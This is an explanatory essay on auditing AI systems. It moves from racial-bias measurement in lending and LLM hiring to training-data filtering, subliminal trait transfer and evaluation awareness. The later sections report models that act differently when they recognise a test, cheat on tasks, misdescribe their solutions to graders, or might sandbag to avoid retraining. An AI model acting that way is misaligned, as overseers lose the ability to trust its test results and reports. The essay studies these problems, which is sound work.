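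*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) analyses both kinds of error and recommends weighting each person by their estimated probability of belonging to each group, instead of assigning them to the most likely one. The weighted result is still biased if approval is related to race among people with the same estimated probabilities. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that auditors generally can't determine the true size of a disparity from such estimates alone.

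Language models can produce more accurate labels than BISG. Dasanaike reported in January 2026 that they reached up to 84.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for BISG, but these figures come from different samples. On 300 Florida voters, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.7% and BISG scored 79.8%. On 10,000 Florida voters, Gemini scored 83.8% and BISG scored 68.2%.

The larger sample had equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, which put BISG at a disadvantage because it is most accurate for white people. BISG also had only each voter's county, and would probably have done better with a more precise location. But Gemini's advantage was greatest for Black voters, where auditors most need it. Gemini correctly identified 81.7% of them, compared with 48.8% for BISG, probably because it used first names as well as surnames. Gemini's errors for Black voters in North Carolina did not rise significantly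 with local income.

The ability that makes redaction unreliable therefore helps auditors measure outcomes. It also lets anyone with a list of names estimate each person's race. Dasanaike's method worked for other sensitive traits, including religious sect in Lebanon, where Gemini picked the right sect out of seven 64.3% of the time. An auditor who uses a commercial model also has to send people's names to an outside company. Smaller models that run on an ordinary computer avoid this. After training on Gemini's labels, one such model reached 79.7% accuracy on a small Florida sample, compared with 76.2% for BISG.

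Using one language model to audit another can also exaggerate the gap between Black and white applicants. If a Black applicant has a typically white name, the hiring model may treat them as white and the auditor's model may label them as white. The audit would then leave out of the Black group the people whom the hiring model treated best.

### From the test to actual use

A test result applies only to the conditions of the test. An auditor can directly measure a lending model's output, which is a price or a decision, but a language model may instead write a summary that influences someone else's decision. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh, Gillis and colleagues (2024) studied how generative systems can pass a reasonable test and still discriminate in use.

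In one experiment, researchers created 250 résumés for a social work job and made four copies of each, with a typically white, Black, Asian or Hispanic name on each copy. Five small language models summarised them. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much of a reference summary's wording a new summary reproduces. Each model's scores differed by no more than 0.02 across the racial groups. Llama 2 7B had the highest average, so a company relying on this test would probably have chosen that model.

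The researchers then had another language model play a hiring manager who read only the summaries. With Llama 2's summaries, it chose white candidates for interviews about 5% more often than Black or Hispanic ones. With Gemma 2 2B's summaries, the largest gap was under 2%. The bias shrank considerably when Llama 2 summarised the résumés without names and the researchers added the names afterwards, so it came mainly from the summaries. Other measures, such as the summaries' length and positivity, would have pointed to Gemma as the fairer choice. A human manager might have reacted differently, and Zollo and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, not a realistic simulation of hiring.

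They found similar problems with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. They used seven language models to write questions designed to elicit offensive statements about women, then put the questions to four chatbots. Llama 3 8B seemed the worst overall, but the best when Mistral 7B wrote the questions. A developer could choose Mistral for innocent reasons and release Llama with a good test result. A developer could also try several question writers and report only the most favourable result.

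The length of the conversation also changed the ranking. When the researchers asked hostile questions about gay people with no earlier conversation, Gemma 2 2B gave more toxic answers than the larger Gemma 2 9B. After a few ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health, the larger model gave more toxic answers. Both models are small and old, but newer ones hold longer conversations and act on their own, so a short test covers even less of what they do. Some may also detect that they are being tested.

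Users can change a system after its developer has tested it. Zollo and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women while varying a setting that users can adjust. With the setting at 3, an automatic classifier rated the four sets as about equally sexualised. At 7 and above, it rated the pictures of Latina women as far more sexualised than the others. A developer who tested the generator only at 3 would have found almost no difference.

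## Can looking inside a model show whether it uses an inferred attribute?

An outcome test covers only the situations the tester chose. As a third option, an auditor who can see a model's internal calculations can check whether the model infers a protected attribute and whether that inference changes its decision. A model may represent an applicant's race internally, perhaps because race helps it interpret a name or a place, without race affecting who gets a loan.

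In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues define a program as making "proxy use" of race if one of its intermediate results is strongly associated with race and also influences the output. Their companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), describes the goal as making systems "simulate ignorance" of an attribute. A system can do this by not inferring the attribute or by not letting the inference affect its decisions.

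### Four lending rules

The following example is based on theirs. A bank lends in four postcodes that have equal numbers of applicants. Everyone in W1 and W2 is white, and everyone in B1 and B2 is Black. In each postcode, half of the applicants are very interested in a loan and half are barely interested. The bank could use any of four rules:

| Who gets an offer | White applicants offered a loan | Black applicants offered a loan | Proxy use of race |
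|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 100% | 0% | Yes, through race itself |
| Everyone in W1 and W2 | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Everyone in W1 and B1 | 50% | 50% | No |
| Very interested people in W1 and W2, barely interested people in B1 and B2 | 50% | 50% | Yes |

The last rule hides discrimination by making offers to Black applicants who will probably decline them. An auditor who compared approval rates by race would find no gap unless they looked only at people who wanted a loan. A paired test that changed the postcode would show that the postcode affects decisions, but it would show the same for the harmless rule based on W1 and B1.

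An applicant's race can be inferred from the postcode under both rules, but reading the program shows that only the last rule uses race. That rule checks whether the applicant lives in W1 or W2. The answer reveals the applicant's race, and reversing that answer reverses the decision. The harmless rule checks whether the applicant lives in W1 or B1, which is equally likely for applicants of either race.

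Real proxies are seldom perfect, so Datta and colleagues measure the association between an intermediate result *X* and an attribute *Z* on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *H*(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Z* is known. Influence is the chance that a decision changes when the auditor replaces one random applicant's intermediate result with another's. In the last rule, the check for W1 or W2 has an association of 1. Its influence is 0.5, because two random applicants have a 50% chance of differing on this check and any difference reverses the decision.

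The association has to hold in both directions. A postcode reveals race, but knowing someone's race still leaves two possible postcodes, so the association is only 0.5. With 50 white and 50 Black postcodes, it would be 0.15. Datta and colleagues chose this measure because a large enough set of inputs will almost always reveal race, so most models would fail a test based on a one-way measure.

They also prove that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements. For example, suppose a program offers a loan whenever the applicant's race matches the majority race in their postcode, so it clearly uses race. A programmer then replaces the race input with a guess based on the postcode. One requirement is that this kind of substitution should not clear a program of using race. But the guess is the postcode's majority race, so the new program compares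 that race with itself and offers everyone a loan. Judged only by its decisions, the new program can't be using race.

Datta and colleagues' definition therefore depends on how a program is written. It would still flag the new program because the guess appears in the code. Two programs that always make the same decisions can therefore get different verdicts. A dishonest company could exploit this by rewriting its code, so Datta and colleagues assume that the company cooperates. Their search can also miss a large number of weak proxies that are influential only together. Someone still has to judge whether a proxy is acceptable. Income, for example, is often an acceptable proxy in lending.

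*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes a looser check. It calculates how much each input contributed to each prediction, then tests whether a classifier can identify people's groups from those contributions. This could reveal that two groups get the same average price for different reasons. However, the contributions may differ only because the groups' incomes differ, so a difference doesn't show that the model inferred anyone's race.

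### Realistic hiring prompts

Datta and colleagues' method works on decision trees, regressions and similar models, which consist of steps an auditor can list. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in each layer, and no single number is labelled "race". In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) looked for race and gender in these activations after finding that ordinary tests had missed substantial bias.

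Researchers gave language models 111 real résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each résumé had several versions that differed only in the name and pronouns, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One instruction explicitly prohibited both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

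With simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points for all four open-weight models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompts. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

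Asking these commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Across the realistic prompts, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's careers page, which suggests that those passages don't explain the direction. The prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, so they were still simpler than real hiring.

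Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names. They added one line saying that the candidate was an active member of the alumni technology network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The open-weight models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, so deleting names would not have removed the bias. Deleting names also does not hide the ethnicity that hobbies and languages suggest.

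### What written explanations leave out

A recruiter may not be able to catch this bias by reading a model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched the commercial models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They then read Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning about 63 résumés for which its decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender. The reasoning never acknowledged this. In one case, the model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because her experience in government computing was transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had an identical résumé, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

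Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on the same set of résumés and on invented loan and university applications. A language model proposed characteristics that might affect decisions and, for each characteristic, wrote pairs of applications that differed in it. The researchers counted an effect as unacknowledged if the model cited the characteristic in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

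In hiring, unacknowledged effects favoured women in five models and Black candidates in five. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points, smaller than Karvonen and Marks found, possibly because the models always reasoned before answering. For loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. The rest described the same debts as too large for one applicant and manageable for the other.

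The models' responses often mentioned race or gender. One race-related characteristic appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Such mentions are hard to interpret, because when Grok's responses described an applicant's background as irrelevant to a loan, the model might have ignored the background or used it anyway. So whether a response mentions race doesn't show whether the model used it.

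*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) reports that reasoning models have particular trouble mentioning cues that the text only implies. Inferred attributes are cues of this kind. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* studied five language models and found that bias in their reasoning was only moderately correlated with bias in their answers, with a correlation below 0.6 in most cases.

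Explanations can still be informative if an auditor compares enough of them. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B write 500 explanations for each version of eight résumé prompts from Karvonen and Marks. They grouped similar sentences and measured how each kind changed the chance of an interview. Calling a candidate overqualified, for example, made rejection more likely. Sentences that helped a candidate appeared more often in explanations for Black women than in those for white men.

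In a statistical model, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between these two groups, though the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. Each explanation could look reasonable on its own, so a rejected candidate who received only one could not see the pattern.

### Editing the race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks could change the activations of the four open-weight models. They treated race and gender as directions in the space of activations, so that a candidate's position along the race direction reflects how strongly the model associates the text with one group or the other. Their edit moves every candidate to the same neutral position. It has four steps, which they repeated for each layer:

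1. They ran the model on invented decision scenarios that signalled people's race and gender, and averaged the activations for each group. For race, this gives two averages, **r**₊ and **r**₋.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers that always vary widely would not dominate. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the direction **u**.
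3. They calculated the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle \mathbf{r}_+, \mathbf{u}\rangle + \langle \mathbf{r}_-, \mathbf{u}\rangle\right)$$

4. While the model read a résumé, they moved each activation **v** to the midpoint for both race and gender:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \sum_{d \,\in\, \{\text{race, gender}\}} \left(\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u}_d\rangle - b_d\right)\mathbf{u}_d$$

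The angle brackets denote how far an activation lies along a direction. Suppose the average is 5 for white candidates and 3 for Black candidates, so the midpoint is 4. The edit moves an activation at 4.8 down by 0.8 and one at 3.1 up by 0.9. Both end at 4, and the parts of each activation at right angles to the race direction stay the same. Unlike linear erasure with LEACE, this edit has no proof that a linear predictor must fail to predict race from the edited activations, so the evidence that it works is its effect on decisions.

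After the edit, gaps in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, including in the college test. The cost to general ability varied. The table shows scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the share of candidates each model accepted when the prompts were realistic:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
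|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit must have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general as well as less biased, although Karvonen and Marks think the changes in acceptance rates mainly reflect the correction of bias. Even with a racial gap of 12 points, the model would have accepted about 59.5% of Black candidates and 47.5% of white candidates before the edit. Afterwards it accepted 67% overall, so both groups did better than the favoured group had done before.

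### Does the edit prove that the models used race?

The college test is the best evidence that the models inferred race and used it. The race direction came from a separate set of scenarios that signalled race through names and explicit labels, not colleges. If editing along that direction also removes a preference for Howard graduates, the college's name probably affected the decision through the model's representation of race.

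Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus. Morehouse, a men's college, signals gender too. The edit could have removed some of this information along with race. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), a study of how models represent their users, found that the directions for different personal attributes were generally very similar. If the same is true of race and prestige, an edit to one will also change the other. An equally large edit along an unrelated direction would help show whether the effect is specific to race.

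Finding an attribute such as race inside a model is weaker evidence that the model uses it than changing the attribute there and checking whether the output changes. Researchers usually look for an attribute with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict the attribute from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the attribute can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

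In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence in three small open-weight models. They asked each model to guess patients' race from sentences in clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. The researchers used probes to find two sets of neurons associated with being Asian, one from explicit mentions of race and the other from indirect clues.

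When Llama made these mistakes, the neurons for indirect clues were more active than those for explicit mentions. But forcing the indirect-clue neurons to strongly negative values left some of the mistakes in place. Doing the same to the explicit-mention neurons eliminated the wrong label and corrected about 80% of the cases. A neuron's activity was therefore a poor guide to its influence on the answer. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network compensated when they suppressed the indirect clues. That would mean the model encodes race redundantly, so an edit with no effect does not prove that the model ignores race.

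A changed answer may also mean only that the edit was strong enough to damage the model. At the most extreme setting, Qwen2.5 7B failed to name a race in 63% of cases. The task asked for race directly, and the researchers did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnoses or treatment.

A probe can also miss an attribute that the model represents. Most probes are linear, so they could not find age in the example of online shopping and cheques. Hu and colleagues note that their method may have missed race information that the models store nonlinearly.

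### Newer models and outside audits

Later studies differ on how common these hiring gaps are. Gao and colleagues found that the OpenAI models they tested favored white names in 2023, favored Black names by 0.61 percentage points in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found no significant differences by race or gender in its hiring task. The models and prompts differed from those of Karvonen and Marks, whose main finding was that small changes to a prompt can make a gap appear. Their 2025 results may also no longer hold for current models.

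*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) supports their finding that instructions are unreliable. In a Japanese corporate setting, five models favoured women, and telling them to ignore gender did not reduce the bias in any of them. Removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of the bias. This is much simpler than editing activations, but it works only if the name is the main clue to gender.

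None of these later studies repeated the edit on Karvonen and Marks' résumés, so the evidence that it works still comes mainly from the people who designed it. Outside auditors could repeat it on open-weight models. The edit requires access to a model's activations, so they would need the developer's help to repeat it on commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude. Karvonen and Marks could test only the behaviour of those models.

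The edit also requires someone to name the attribute and collect labelled examples of it. Karvonen and Marks covered only race (Black and white candidates) and gender (men and women). The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues doesn't need a list of attributes or access to a model's activations, and it found effects that few auditors would have looked for. For example, two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3 to 4 percentage points more often than informal ones. But the search tests only behaviour, and it relies on a model to propose the characteristics to test, so it can't find a bias involving a characteristic that the model doesn't propose.

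Internal evidence would be most useful if it could warn of bias before a company uses a prompt that brings it out. Karvonen and Marks explored this by looking for internal features that influenced a model's yes-or-no answer under simple prompts. Models in which more of these features related to race or gender seemed to develop larger gaps under realistic prompts. The researchers had too few models to be confident, and they could not reliably predict which instructions against bias would fail. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (November 2026) describes a "Causal Auditor" that would let résumé reviewers swap concepts inside a model and see whether its assessment changed, but presents the tool as speculative.

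## Do the same limits apply to general-purpose AI models?

A lender's model makes one kind of decision, and people worry that it decides unfairly. Developers of general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT also worry about dangerous abilities, such as detailed knowledge of biological weapons, and about dispositions, such as a tendency to cheat or exceed instructions. They can check for these in the same two ways. They can remove documents about a dangerous subject and certify that the model never trained on them, or they can test how the finished model behaves.

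The remaining documents may still contain the information the developer removed, as the purchase log still contained information about age. Test results are useful only if the model behaves the same way in real use. Its behaviour should therefore not depend on whether it is being tested, just as it should not depend on a protected attribute.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

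In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, some with documents on the subject and some without. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

A language model compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the general training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further review. The rest were flagged. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for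 training.

A list of deleted documents does not show what a model failed to learn, so O'Brien and colleagues needed an outcome test to check whether their input rule had worked. They started with a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

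On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge. The scores may still partly measure skill at guessing. The filtered models' scores often rose when the researchers added deliberately false documents about the subject to the training data, perhaps because the models got better at using clues in the questions.

The main advantage of filtering was that it made the missing knowledge harder to teach to the models later. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them. Retraining could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The researchers also retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add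 after training to disrupt a model's processing of harmful text, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

The retraining used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this is not a large amount in absolute terms. They think the harder obstacle for an attacker would be obtaining good documents, which takes money and expertise.

Filtered models regained much of the ability when they received the relevant information at run time. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract was included with the question. A certificate that a model never trained on a subject therefore doesn't cover what the model can do with a search engine, although a person who can search for the text may need little help from the model. Circuit breaking made it harder for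 models to use the supplied text, so it complements filtering, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack the researchers tried.

Filtering seems to work less well for dispositions than for knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that models trained on the rest were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or too compliant without any precise knowledge. If they are right, redundant encoding explains the difference. A developer can delete most of the documents that teach a laboratory technique, but nearly any large collection of human writing contains examples of cruelty and dishonesty.

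### Facts that no document states

A filter that looks for documents about a subject can miss a fact implied only by many documents together. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models could infer such facts. They gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these places and other cities. They left out every city within 2,000 kilometres of the renamed one, so that no single example would reveal the answer, and added random error to the distances.

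The model trained on about 5,000 examples per city. When the researchers asked it to identify "City 50337" without showing it any of the distances, it named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the city's country and local food. No training document identified City 50337 as Paris, so a filter for such documents would have removed nothing.

Another of their five tasks closely resembles the purchase log with its many weak traits. The researchers trained models on individual flips of a biased coin. A head is only 8/7 times as likely from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time as from one that lands heads 70% of the time, and telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Yet 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models gave probabilities for the coin's bias that correctly identified which coin they had trained on.

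An inspector who has a model read the documents may still miss such hidden facts. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 training examples into a prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed the city and coin tasks. It had learned more from training on the examples than from reading a sample of them. However, the researchers did not let it reason step by step, and GPT-4 did better in early trials.

The researchers called the ability unreliable and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way. That judgement may be out of date, because GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, and both are now far behind the best models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses a related result, in which models could describe the behaviour they had been trained to display.

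This experiment closely resembles redundant encoding in one respect, since many documents each carry a little of the same information. But GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there. It had to identify which familiar city fitted the distances, which is easier than discovering a laboratory method that no document describes. Every example also used the same label for the city, whereas real clues would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents.

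The two cases also differ in when the clues are needed. A lender's model can infer an applicant's age only if the clues are in that applicant's file. A language model can absorb clues during training and use them years later, so an inspector would need to check the whole training set. O'Brien and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring because their models didn't piece the missing biology together from the remaining text, though a much larger model might.

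### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only the outputs that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They train a "student" model on these outputs, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. In some cases, the student says "cat" far more often than it did before this training.

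Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed between models only when the teacher and student came from the same starting model, or from closely matched ones. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that both begin with the same weights and that a small change Δ in the weights gives the teacher its trait. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about *J*Δ, where *J* measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's, its weights change by

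$$\eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

where η depends on the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. A student built from a different model has a different *J*, so the result may not hold. The calculation doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. It also assumes that the teacher got its trait from retraining, while the teacher in the experiment above only received an instruction.

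Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves a model's original weights alone and adds a small set of adjustable ones. The effect was weak when this set was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the model's opening instruction, which told it what it was called. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After it trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using one size of LoRA, the results were:

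| Name in the instruction during training | Name in the instruction during the test | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| Qwen | No instruction | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |
| ChatGPT | No instruction | 13.0% |

An auditor who trained with one name and tested with another would have found little or no effect. The paper's title may overstate the finding, though. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when they trained those models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose the service's training method.

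As in redundant encoding, information survives the removal of everything that visibly refers to it. Anyone with enough data can infer age from purchases, but the numbers pass on a preference for wolves only to a model closely related to the teacher. Even the strongest predictor an auditor could train on the numbers might not detect the preference, and the student could still acquire it. A certificate for data written by a model would therefore need to record which model wrote it as well as what the text contains.

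Comparing the teacher and student models can also help. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who eliminated the effect by excluding from training the tokens that the two models would have predicted differently.

### Can a model recognise a test?

If a filter can't guarantee that a model is safe, the developer has to test how the model behaves. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish such tests from real use. A model may have this ability without using it, just as it may be able to infer a protected attribute without using that attribute.

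Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025. They showed each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources to nine leading models and asked whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best area under the curve in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task.

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange arose from a genuine need, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones.

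Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues found that choosing questions separately for each model raised the area by up to 0.08. An auditor who uses a fixed set of questions could therefore underestimate what a model recognises, which is the same weakness as in Feldman and colleagues' certificate.

Other features of the transcripts could make the models look better or worse at recognising tests than they are. Every model rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, and which model was in the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores. If many of the real transcripts came from Claude, they would therefore seem easier to tell from tests. The tests in the sample were also mostly short questions and answers, while the real transcripts included many long coding sessions, so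 the models may partly have recognised the type of task.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of a certain kind but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the tests, testers will find misbehaviour in 6% of all tests. If it recognises every test, they will find none. Running more tests doesn't correct this underestimate, though it does reduce the errors caused by small samples in a lending audit.

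Li and colleagues point out that a model might also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it recognises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, warns that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of ability if it recognises that showing a dangerous ability could lead to retraining or withdrawal.

Developers have known about the problem for some time. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Later that month, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities for blackmail and murder. Anthropic explained that the model had often said it recognised the scenarios, so the company did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025).

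By late 2026, developers were reporting that models often acted on their awareness of being tested. In safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had another model inspect Mythos's internal activity and score how far awareness of the test shaped its choices. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the awareness was connected to a specific choice or action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

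The post's main criticism is that Anthropic did not say whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the test results. The 43% might include many choices unrelated to safety.

In late 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length, according to the trade news site Forkast. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 43% because the tests and the ways of detecting awareness were different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be considered together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

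A small outside experiment measured the effect on behaviour directly. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the test was a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. The researcher ran the task with and without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This is a paired test, with the line taking the place of the name on a résumé:

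| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If Fable 5.2 behaved in real use as it did without the line, a tester who saw only the results with the line would underestimate its cheating almost fivefold. The author calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the result comes from one task. The line may also have reminded the model to behave well, which would reduce cheating even if being tested had no effect on its behavior.

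The same post also describes a problem with grading. Across a larger set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. The author at first suspected that the graders had wrongly flagged some honest runs, but closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its solutions in those runs, so a tester who trusted its descriptions would have counted them as honest.

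Earlier evidence suggested a smaller effect. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. Fable 5.2's result may mean that the effect is growing, though one task is too little to establish a trend.

### Why realistic tests are hard to build

The obvious remedy, making tests look like real use, is difficult because many features of a situation can indicate that it is a test. Li and colleagues, for example, used questions about the user's phrasing, whether the user seems to know the answer already, and whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. Correcting one of these features leaves the others in place, just as an inspector who deletes one proxy for age leaves other proxies.

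Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on transcripts from two sets of tasks modelled on real work, one in software and the other in various professions. When they asked the model whether the motive behind a transcript was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance, it hardly ever answered that it was a test. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it identified them as tests more than 89% of the time. A designer who asked only the first question would have considered the tasks realistic.

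The bound that Jovanović and colleagues used for approval rates shows roughly how realistic tests would have to be. It guarantees that a model's rate of misbehaviour in tests is within 5 percentage points of its rate in real use only if no predictor can distinguish tests from real use with a balanced accuracy above 52.5%. But a predictor with an area under the curve of 0.89, like Claude Opus 4.6 in Li and colleagues' study, must have a balanced accuracy of at least 76% at some cut-off, so the bound for those transcripts would allow a gap of at least 53 points. The actual gap could be far smaller, since a model may recognise a test and behave no differently.

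Some cues can't be removed because they are part of what the test is meant to measure, a difficulty lenders also face with income. A test of whether a model would commit blackmail has to include an opportunity for blackmail, which few users provide. Anthropic's alignment researchers therefore ask whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. They choose their main examples from transcripts in which the model doesn't mention a test, but they acknowledge that this is far from conclusive.

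### Testing on real conversations

Another approach is to test a model on real conversations instead of imitations. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having a new model write a replacement. The user's messages are genuine, so they contain none of the signs that a test designer might leave.

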